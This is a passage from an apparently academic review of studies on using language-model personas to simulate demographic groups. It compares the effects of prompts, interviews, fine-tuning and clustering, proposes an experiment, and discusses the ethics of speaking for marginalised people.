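But Lutz and colleagues compared the self-descriptions only with one another. A Black persona with few distinctive words sounds more like a White one, but it may not match how Black people describe themselves. One model turned "Mr. Jeanbaptiste", whose surname is associated with Black Americans, into "a 35-year-old history enthusiast from Paris". Such a description would probably not mention resilience, so it would count as an improvement even though the model had missed the identity.

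Part of the gain in variety from names also comes from the method. For each group, the researchers collected 100 replies to every label prompt, but ten replies for each of ten names. Ten different prompts would produce more varied text than one prompt even if names had no other advantage.

The survey questions provide a better check, because Lutz and colleagues could compare the models' answers with those of real group members. The table gives the average distance between the two for OLMo-2-7B, the model that did best. Random answers would give a distance of 0.25.

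| How the prompt conveys identity | Direct instruction | Third person | Mock interview |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name | 0.14 | 0.14 | 0.14 |
| Label | 0.14 | 0.14 | 0.12 |
| Category with its value | 0.14 | 0.14 | 0.12 |

Names made no difference to the model's opinions. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that a name gives a model access to what group members write, since that writing includes their opinions. The interview helped, but only when it stated race and gender outright. A surname may be too weak a signal to affect a survey answer, but it could still keep words like "heritage" out of a self-description because it wouldn't prompt them.

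### Adding what a person has said

Some researchers give a model much more than a label or a name. In *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People*, Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) used an AI interviewer to hold two-hour spoken interviews with 1,052 Americans about their life stories and views on society. The transcripts averaged about 6,500 words. To simulate a person, the researchers put that person's whole transcript into a model's prompt and told the model to imitate them.

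They then compared the simulated answers with the real person's answers to 177 questions from the General Social Survey. When people retook the survey two weeks later, they repeated 81% of their original answers on average. The model, when prompted with the interviews, matched 69% of the original answers. Dividing 69 by 81 to account for people's own inconsistency gives a score of 0.85. The table shows this score for other kinds of prompt.

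| What the prompt contained | Score |
|---|---|
| Age, gender, race and political ideology | 0.71 |
| A short paragraph the person wrote about themselves | 0.70 |
| The person's answers to other survey questions, a personality test and economic games | 0.76 |
| A random fifth of the interview | 0.79 |
| A bullet-point summary of the interview | 0.83 |
| The full interview | 0.85 |

(The score for survey answers comes from a random sample of 100 participants.)

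These results suggest that information about the person helps much more than the person's own voice. GPT-4o's bullet points kept the facts but removed the speaker's way of talking, and the score fell by only 0.02. The short paragraphs were in people's own words but contained far fewer facts, and on these questions they did no better than four demographic labels. They did help the model predict personality, which people probably describe when they introduce themselves.

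If a member's way of writing led the model towards other members' text, the paragraphs should have done better on the survey and the summaries worse. The backstories that Kang and colleagues used are also evidence against this explanation, since they improved the simulation of partisans even though a model had generated them.

The success of interviews is compatible with the training-text explanation but doesn't support it, because nearly any theory of why labels work badly would predict that 6,500 words about somebody work better. An interview would help an outsider too. A sighted man who reads a two-hour conversation with a blind woman will predict her opinions better than one who knows only that she is blind.

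Interviews also made accuracy more even across groups. The gap between the best- and worst-predicted political groups was 12.4 percentage points with demographic labels alone and 7.9 with interviews. The gap between racial groups fell from 3.3 to 2.1 points. Park and colleagues didn't ask outsiders to predict the answers, though, so it isn't clear whether the errors that disappeared were ones outsiders would have made.

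Interviews didn't significantly reduce the model's errors in the economic games, where people made choices about real money. The simulated people also reacted far too strongly in psychology experiments. In one experiment on power and trust, the effect size (Cohen's d) was 0.33 among real participants, 2.97 among people simulated from interviews, and 5.52 among those simulated from demographic labels. Cohen's d is inflated when simulated people answer too much alike, so interviews may have reduced flattening here, but they left a lot of it.

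*From Demographics to Survey Anchors* (2026) isolates the effect of added information more cleanly. It simulates the same people with two prompts, mostly using data from SHARE, a multi-country survey. One prompt contains seven facts about a person, including age, income and marital status. The other adds about 175 of the person's survey answers. Neither prompt contains the person's own writing, so their writing style can't explain any improvement.

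This design could test for out-group misportrayal if the researchers also showed both prompts to human outsiders and asked them to predict the person's answers. If the model's errors with the seven-fact prompt were close to the outsiders' errors in direction and size, the model would be guessing as they do. If the model and the outsiders also improved on the same questions with the longer prompt, the added information would be enough to explain the gain.

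However, adding facts about a person to the prompt doesn't always offset the effect of the identity label. Pew simulated Hispanic adults using prompts with dozens of survey answers, and the simulated adults still showed far more interest in the World Cup than real Hispanic adults did.

### Training on members' answers

Researchers can also keep the prompt the same and train the model further. Surveys and experiments record who gave each answer, information that most web text lacks. If models echo outsiders because that information is missing, training on survey or experimental data should help most with groups whose own writing the model couldn't previously identify.

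Wang, Hunt and colleagues (2025), a different team, tried this in *Can Finetuing LLMs on Small Human Samples Increase Heterogeneity*. They used a game in which 929 American adults had played robbers choosing between two beaches that each held treasure. A queen announced where she had put new security measures, but she might have been lying. Players estimated the chances that the measures were at the first beach, the second or both, then chose a beach to rob or gave up.

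The researchers gave GPT-4.1 each player's demographic details and had it play the game. Across 929 simulated players, it produced only 19 different combinations of the three estimates, compared with 340 among real players. After training on about 30 real players' responses, it produced 374. Another version, trained on examples drawn as evenly as possible from each ethnic group, produced 244.

Training also at least halved the distance between the model's estimates and those of real players. The untrained model had nearly always robbed the beach it rated most likely to have the new security, which real players did only 24.7% of the time. Models trained on a quarter of the players in every version of the game did so at a rate within a percentage point of the real players'.

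These are large improvements for so little data, but they probably have little to do with identity. Adding demographic details to the prompt didn't meaningfully improve the results, so players from different groups may have played similarly. The model seems to have learned how people in general play this game, so training on outsiders' answers might have taught it just as much about members.

The result for ethnic groups does not fit the prediction about author linkage either. Training on examples drawn evenly across groups didn't consistently help minority groups, and the model's estimates remained closest to those of White players. This is only weak evidence against the explanation, because an even sample of about 30 people contains just a handful from each group. The measure also makes small groups look worse, since the estimates of a few people form a ragged distribution that even a perfect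 model wouldn't match. If White players were the largest group, they would have had an advantage for that reason alone.

The trained models were also not good enough to replace the experiment. The original analysis contained 22 statistical relationships, 13 of them significant. The best trained model reproduced 10 of the 13 in the right direction, but it also produced significant relationships in a third of the cases where the human data showed none.

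### Training on what members write

Dahiya used members' ordinary public writing instead of answers to a questionnaire. *Mind the Gaps* calls the approach a "mixture of minds". The system simulates its merchants in four steps:

1. The system picks people who have written a lot in public and trains a program to tell their writing apart. The program learns to place two samples by the same person close together and samples by different people far apart.
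2. It assigns every other piece of text to the person whose writing it most resembles, which sorts the collection into clusters.
3. For each cluster, it trains a separate add-on to Gemma 4 12B, an open model from 2026. It trained 420 of these and kept 400.
4. It tests each one on survey questions that another model extracted from the newest 20% of the cluster's text.

Clustering people by their writing comes closer than any persona prompt to modelling them from what they write as themselves. It doesn't need a label such as race to stand in for the group. If the problem is that texts aren't linked to the people who wrote them, clustering is a promising way around it.

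The results don't show whether it worked for that reason. On questions with a graded scale, the median cluster scored 0.775, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is the largest possible error. That is an average error of 0.9 points on a five-point scale. Most of the questions appeared in both a positive and a negative version, so a program that always chose the midpoint would score 0.75 when the true answer was "agree" or "disagree", and 0.5 when it was "strongly agree" or "strongly disagree". The median cluster did better than such a program would, though perhaps not by much.

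Dahiya compares the score with those of earlier systems, which used other people and other questions, and acknowledges that the comparison is only indicative. A comparison with plain Gemma 4 on the merchants' questions would be more useful, but the paper gives no such score, so how much the members' writing contributed is unknown. The predictions were still too positive by 0.44 scale points on average, and errors varied widely within clusters.

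Besides members' writing, the training data included demographics and psychological traits that language models had inferred from the merchants' text, and an invented sequence of emotions that the system added leading up to each response. These additions could reintroduce an outsider's assumptions. If a model guesses from a merchant's writing that he is an older man, and then supplies the emotions it associates with older men, the system learns a stereotype along with what he wrote.

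Two earlier studies give better evidence that the source of the text matters, though neither involves prompting a model to speak as a member of a group. *Exposing Bias in Online Communities through Large-Scale Language Models* (2023) trained separate copies of one model, GPT-Neo, on text from different online communities. After this training, most copies produced text that favoured Christianity. The copy trained on WallStreetBets, a Reddit forum about trading shares, produced text that was hostile to Christians and Muslims and favourable to Judaism. The copies differed only in their training text, so that text must have caused the difference in their output.

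*Generative Language Models Exhibit Social Identity Biases* (2023) trained models on tweets by American partisans, then had them complete sentences about "we" and "they". Afterward, sentences about "they" were almost seven times as likely to be negative as sentences about "we". When the researchers repeated the training without the positive sentences about the writers' own side, the model's sentences about "we" became more neutral. When they removed the negative sentences about the other side as well, the model also lost its initial, generally positive tone.

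A fairly small amount of further training can change how a model portrays a group, and removing one kind of sentence can change it again. The training-text explanation can be right only if this is true. But that explanation is about who wrote the sentences, and the researchers selected them by tone and by whom they described. Tone doesn't reliably show who wrote a sentence, since members can write harshly about their own group and outsiders can write warmly about it.

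### The missing experiment

None of these studies changes only who wrote the training text. To do that, researchers would train some copies of a model on text about a group by its members and other copies on text about the same group by outsiders, then give all the copies the same identity prompt.

Blind people would be a good group to study, provided a pilot study confirmed that blind and sighted people answer the test questions differently. The researchers would collect forum posts that mention blindness and sort them by whether the author had said they were blind. The two sets would need to match in length, topic and format. Otherwise, a difference between the models might arise only because blind people write more about screen readers and sighted people more about guide dogs.

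One model would learn from the blind authors' posts, one from the sighted authors' posts and one from an equal mixture. The test questions should cover subjects that appear in neither set, such as immigration. Models trained on answers to the test questions would reproduce those answers, so the result would be trivial.

The table shows what three explanations predict, using the same invented hardship ratings as before. The general population averages 2.5, members 3.0 and outsiders imitating them 3.5.

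| Explanation | Trained on members' text | Trained on an equal mixture | Trained on outsiders' text |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model reproduces the text it learned from | 3.0 | 3.25 | 3.5 |
| The model doubles the group's difference from the population | 3.5 | 4.0 | 4.5 |
| Later tuning alone determines the portrayal | 3.5 | 3.5 | 3.5 |

(The last row assumes that the people who wrote the tuning examples share the outsiders' view.)

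A rating of 3.5 appears in every row, so identifying the cause would require comparing all three models. If the training text affects the ratings, they should rise with the outsiders' share of that text. If the models also exaggerate, the one trained only on members' text should give higher ratings than the members do. To separate the effect of tuning, the researchers would tune all three models in the same way and test each one before and after.

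The remaining rival explanation is that the wording of the prompt makes the models bring up eyesight. Researchers could check this by counting how often each model mentions eyesight when asked about immigration. If even the model trained on blind authors' writing does so constantly, and those authors don't, the wording is probably responsible. Researchers could also train a fourth model on stories in which sighted people write as blind people, to test whether first-person imitation does more damage than ordinary writing about blind people.

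The main practical difficulty is that any existing model has already been trained on a lot of text about blind people by unknown authors, and further training would add to that text without removing it. For a cleaner test, researchers could train small models from scratch on a collection from which they had removed every passage that mentions blindness except the ones being tested. This would cost more, and a small model might not play a role well enough to be worth testing. Further training of an existing model is a reasonable first attempt, as long as the researchers draw conclusions only from the differences between the copies.

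A positive result would show that outsiders' text can make a model sound like an outsider. Whether it did so in GPT-4 would still depend on how much of its training text about each group was written by outsiders, which nobody has measured. A negative result would be more decisive. If a model whose training text about blindness was all written by blind people still answered as sighted people imagine blind people would, then who wrote the text could not be the main cause, at least in models of that size.

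## What is wrong with an outsider's portrayal

Wang and colleagues think it matters whether a model learned its portrayal of blind people from blind people or from sighted ones, though a pollster might care only whether the resulting figures are correct. They argue that outsiders have a long and harmful history of speaking in place of marginalised groups, and that some of their concerns would remain even if the models' technical faults disappeared.

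Two examples come from disability. Some researchers have blindfolded sighted people instead of recruiting blind participants. Someone who has worn a blindfold for ten minutes lacks the habits a blind person has built up over years, such as using a cane or a screen reader, so the two cross a room or use a website differently. In the case of autism, the medical treatment that carers and relatives may call for has displaced the accommodation and reduced stigma that autistic people themselves prefer.

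Wearing a blindfold gives a sighted person false data about blindness. A carer, by contrast, could describe an autistic person's day accurately and still ask for something that person doesn't want, so knowing the facts about a group doesn't settle who should say what the group needs.

### Speaking for others

The argument draws on *The Problem of Speaking for Others*, a philosophical essay in which Alcoff (1991) asks whether it is ever valid to speak for people who are unlike oneself or less privileged, and by what criteria. She starts with academics like herself, whose positions authorise them to build theories about other people's needs and goals.

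Wang and colleagues cite her for the idea that a speaker's social position can affect the meaning and truth of what they say. When a blind man says "Strangers grab my arm," he is reporting his own experience, but a sighted man who says it in his place is guessing. Wang and colleagues therefore consider it more serious to replace women with a language model when the question is what it is like to be a woman in America than when it is about immigration.

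Alcoff describes a strong current in feminism that rejects speaking for others, even for other women, as arrogant and politically illegitimate, but she doesn't condemn the practice in every case. In Stanford University's *Philosopher Wendy Salkin tackles the ethics of speaking for others*, Salkin credits Alcoff's essay with drawing her to the subject. She has since worked out some exceptions. According to the article's summary, a non-member may speak for a marginalised group when a forum excludes its members, when always having to speak for the group would burden them, or when they have asked the non-member to do so.

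A company that simulates blind customers will rarely meet these conditions. Blind people haven't asked a model to represent them, and they are missing from the survey only because the company chose not to invite them. A better reason for simulating them is to reduce the burden on them. *Measuring Epistemic Unfairness for Algorithmic Decision-Making* (2026) lists "epistemic exploitation" as an injustice in which marginalised people have to do too much of the work of informing others. If ten firms want to ask the same few hundred blind volunteers about ticket machines, it would be considerate to spare them the tenth interview, but the firms could also do that by sharing the answers from the first.

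When a researcher publishes a model's output as the views of blind people, strictly speaking it is the researcher who speaks for them, not the model. Blind people can challenge a human spokesperson who misrepresents them, but they may never learn that a company has simulated them.

### Wronging someone as a source of knowledge

*Testimonial Injustice* (Fricker, 2007) describes the wrong a hearer does to a speaker when prejudice leads the hearer to give her less credibility than she deserves. Fricker's example comes from the screenplay of *The Talented Mr Ripley*. Marge Sherwood rightly suspects that Tom Ripley has murdered her fiancé, and the fiancé's father replies, "Marge, there's female intuition, and then there are facts." He misses the truth about his son's death, and he also wrongs Marge as someone who knows something. He may mean well, and the stereotype can silence her even if neither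 of them consciously believes it.

A simulated survey is a different case, because nobody asks a blind person anything and so nobody disbelieves her answer. Fricker also recognises a pre-emptive form of testimonial injustice, in which prejudice against a group keeps others from seeking its members' testimony. This fits better, but a firm that simulates all its customers to save money may have no prejudice against the blind ones. Some philosophers therefore drop the requirement of prejudice and count any important interference with a person's capacity to give knowledge as an injustice.

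That broader definition needs a limit, because an ordinary poll questions perhaps a thousand people and does not wrong the people it leaves out. The complaint against a simulation must be only that someone reports a group's views when nobody in the group had a chance to give them.

*Testimonial Injustice and Mutual Recognition* (2021) discusses a further distinction of Fricker's, between an active informant and a passive source of information. A blind informant can object that a question makes no sense, or raise a problem that the researcher hadn't thought of. A developer who trains a model on her old forum posts gives her no chance to do either, and so is using her only as a source. But the same would be true of a model trained entirely on blind people's writing, because this is an objection to replacing people, whoever's view the model echoes.

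The harms specific to an outsider's portrayal depend on how it affects readers. Wang and colleagues warn that it can reinforce stereotypes and lead to "double consciousness", W. E. B. Du Bois's term for marginalised people seeing themselves through the eyes of a dominant group. They didn't measure either effect in people who had read the models' answers, so the argument for these harms relies on the history of people imitating other groups. That history gives little reason to worry about White Americans, though they are the group for which the models sounded most consistently like outsiders when discussing life in America.

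### Whether members' answers are the right standard

Members of a group disagree with one another, so there may be no single in-group view for a model to match. Some autistic people want medical treatment. Others can't express a preference in words, and their relatives may be the best guides available. Treating one member's view as the group's can also be wrong in itself. Townsend and Lupin discuss people whom others treat as a group's spokesperson, though neither they nor the group see them as one. Salkin mentions the only Black person in a room, whom the others treat as speaking for all Black people.

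A faithful set of simulated answers would vary in the same way as members' own answers, rather than match a single view. This is why the three-way comparison needed 100 members of each group. Those 100 may not represent the group, however, because people who join a paid survey site may differ from those who don't.

Another objection is that people may flatter their own group. In *Adaptive Data Collection for Latin-American Community-sourced Evaluation of Stereotypes (LACES)*, Ivetta, Palombini and colleagues (2025) worked with 83 people from 15 countries to collect 4,789 associations between a nationality and an attribute, such as Uruguayans and hospitality. Participants rated the statement "This is a known association in my region" from 1 (completely unknown) to 5 (very well known).

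| Kind of attribute | Own nationality | Other nationalities | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 4.27 | 3.53 | 0.74 |
| Neutral | 4.20 | 3.57 | 0.63 |
| Negative | 3.51 | 3.43 | 0.08 |

Participants recognised positive and neutral stereotypes of their own country much more readily than those of other countries, presumably because they hear them more often. This difference almost vanished for negative stereotypes. Ivetta and colleagues suggest that people were protecting their group's image.

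The results may have other explanations. Chileans may say unflattering things about Argentines mainly when no Argentines are listening, and participants were asked only about what was known in their own region. Participants also rated different sets of stereotypes, so the negative ones about their own countries may have been more obscure. The results don't show that people misdescribe their own lives, because participants judged whether an association was known, not whether it was true.

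If members do flatter themselves, an outsider's impression is a poor correction, because outsiders have their own reasons to flatter or disparage the group. Records of what people do would be a better correction.

A third objection is that collecting "women's answers" as a standard may itself reinforce the idea that women's answers belong together. Lin's *Six Fallacies in Substituting Large Language Models for Human Participants* lists "essentializing identities" as a fallacy, and Wang and colleagues have the same worry about identity prompts. In tasks where they wanted only varied replies, GPT-4 used openings such as "Hey sis" when speaking as a Black woman and "Hey buddy" when speaking as a White man. Llama-2 began most of its replies as a Black woman with "Oh, girl". Wang and colleagues collected no human answers for these tasks, so we don't know how often Black women would write this,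 but they are unlikely to do so most of the time.

Comparing a model's answers with those of a group's members doesn't have to assume that identity matters. The comparison can show that identity doesn't matter, as it did in the labelling tasks. A designer who only wants variety can also leave race and gender out of the prompt. Wang and colleagues tried personality types, political leanings, star signs and short invented biographies as well, and for every model at least one of these gave as wide a range of replies as demographic labels did. The biographies usually did best, although the models tended to repeat details from them, which inflated one of the three measures.

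### Fidelity and accuracy

The dispute over flattery mixes two standards. A portrayal can match what members say about themselves, or it can match how they live and act. These differ whenever people misremember, flatter themselves or don't know why they do something.

| Use | Standard | What to check the model against |
|---|---|---|
| Describing what it is like to belong to a group | Fidelity | Members' own accounts |
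| Opinion polling | Fidelity | Members' answers to the same questions |
| Labelling messages as a group's members would | Fidelity | Members' labels |
| Forecasting sales or turnout | Accuracy | Purchases or voting records |
| Testing whether blind people can use a website | Accuracy | Blind people using the website |
| Finding out why patients don't take their medicine | Both | Patients' explanations and pharmacy records |

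CVS Health asked its simulated people the last of these questions. A patient might say that she forgets her pills when the records show that she stops collecting them whenever the price rises. A model that echoed her pharmacist might then predict her behaviour better than one that reproduced her own explanation. So coming from an outsider doesn't in itself make a portrayal defective for forecasting, but it does for an opinion poll, which is meant to report what people say.

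*Justice After Identity* (Neuman, 2026), a draft about using language models to reason about fairness, distinguishes three degrees of fidelity. A model may use a group's typical vocabulary, match its average survey answers, or reproduce how its members weigh conflicting interests and disagree among themselves. Neuman thinks only the last would justify treating a persona as a serious simulation of someone's moral reasoning. He suggests testing for this with people whose identities suggest conflicting views, such as poor conservatives or wealthy women, because a model that relies on a single stereotype will get them wrong.

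Neither standard is enough when people have a right to take part in a decision. Neuman points out that people have political standing as well as opinions, so a government that owes a community a consultation can't meet that duty by asking a model what the community would say. He calls this "technocratic ventriloquism". For the same reason, an accurate forecast of an election doesn't replace the election. In *Silence and Institutional Prejudice*, Fricker likewise ties political freedom to getting a fair hearing when contesting wrongful treatment, and argues that police, juries and complaints panels must provide that hearing.

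Members could also take part much earlier. Stranisci and colleagues want developers to consult affected groups about how training datasets represent them, because machine-learning methods alone can't determine what counts as erasing an identity.

### When a model may stand in for people

Scientific American's *Can AI Replace Human Research Participants?* reports on a review led by William Agnew of Carnegie Mellon University. The review covered 13 papers and technical reports and three commercial products that replace human participants with language models or propose to. The benefits claimed for this typically include saving time and money, reducing risk to participants, and increasing diversity by simulating vulnerable people who might not come forward.

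Agnew and his co-authors are among those who reject replacement, concluding that it conflicts with the basic values of research on people, which are to represent, include and understand them. *Mechanism Plausibility in Generative Agent-Based Modeling* (2026) cites another objection from their review, value lock-in. A model preserves the attitudes in its training data at one point in time, so if blind people changed their minds about something next year, their simulated counterparts would not. *StereoTales* (2026) cites another argument against replacement, that models lack consent, autonomy and a body.

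Research on suicide is the hardest case for this position, because the questions may endanger participants. Matt Hodgkinson, a council member of the Committee on Publication Ethics, nevertheless told Scientific American that simulating these participants is "so incredibly risky", since false answers could misinform treatment. A researcher can't rule out false answers without comparing them with what people at risk have said, and the simulation was supposed to make asking them unnecessary. Interviews from earlier studies, where they exist, might provide that comparison. Judging the answers by how convincing they sound would not work, because when GPT-3 answered questions about experiencing video games as art, readers rated its answers as more humanlike than those people had written.

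Andrew Hundt, also of Carnegie Mellon, would accept models for preliminary testing, provided researchers set the synthetic data aside once the real study begins. This is easier to defend than replacing participants with models, because real participants will expose many of the model's mistakes. A pilot can still cause harm if it leads researchers to drop a question that members of the group would have found important.

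Lin would allow somewhat more, and treats models as simulation tools for role-play, quick tests of hypotheses and computational modelling, as long as researchers validate the output against human data. Neuman would let policymakers use validated personas to anticipate objections to a proposal, as long as the people affected can correct the personas. Wang and colleagues do not condemn identity prompts altogether, and accept that researchers may want them for pilot studies, when human studies would cost too much, or when the material would distress participants. They are most permissive about labelling, where they found the least misportrayal.

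*The Generative Reasonable Person* (2025) is more favourable to simulation. It applies simulated respondents to the law's "reasonable person", the imaginary figure whose conduct courts use as a standard, and raises the possibility of simulated juries. It cites substantial evidence that models can approximate human judgements in many domains, but it also cites Alcoff and accepts that simulating marginalised groups raises the problem of speaking for others. Evidence about people in general gives only partial support for simulating particular groups, because it can hide large errors about them.
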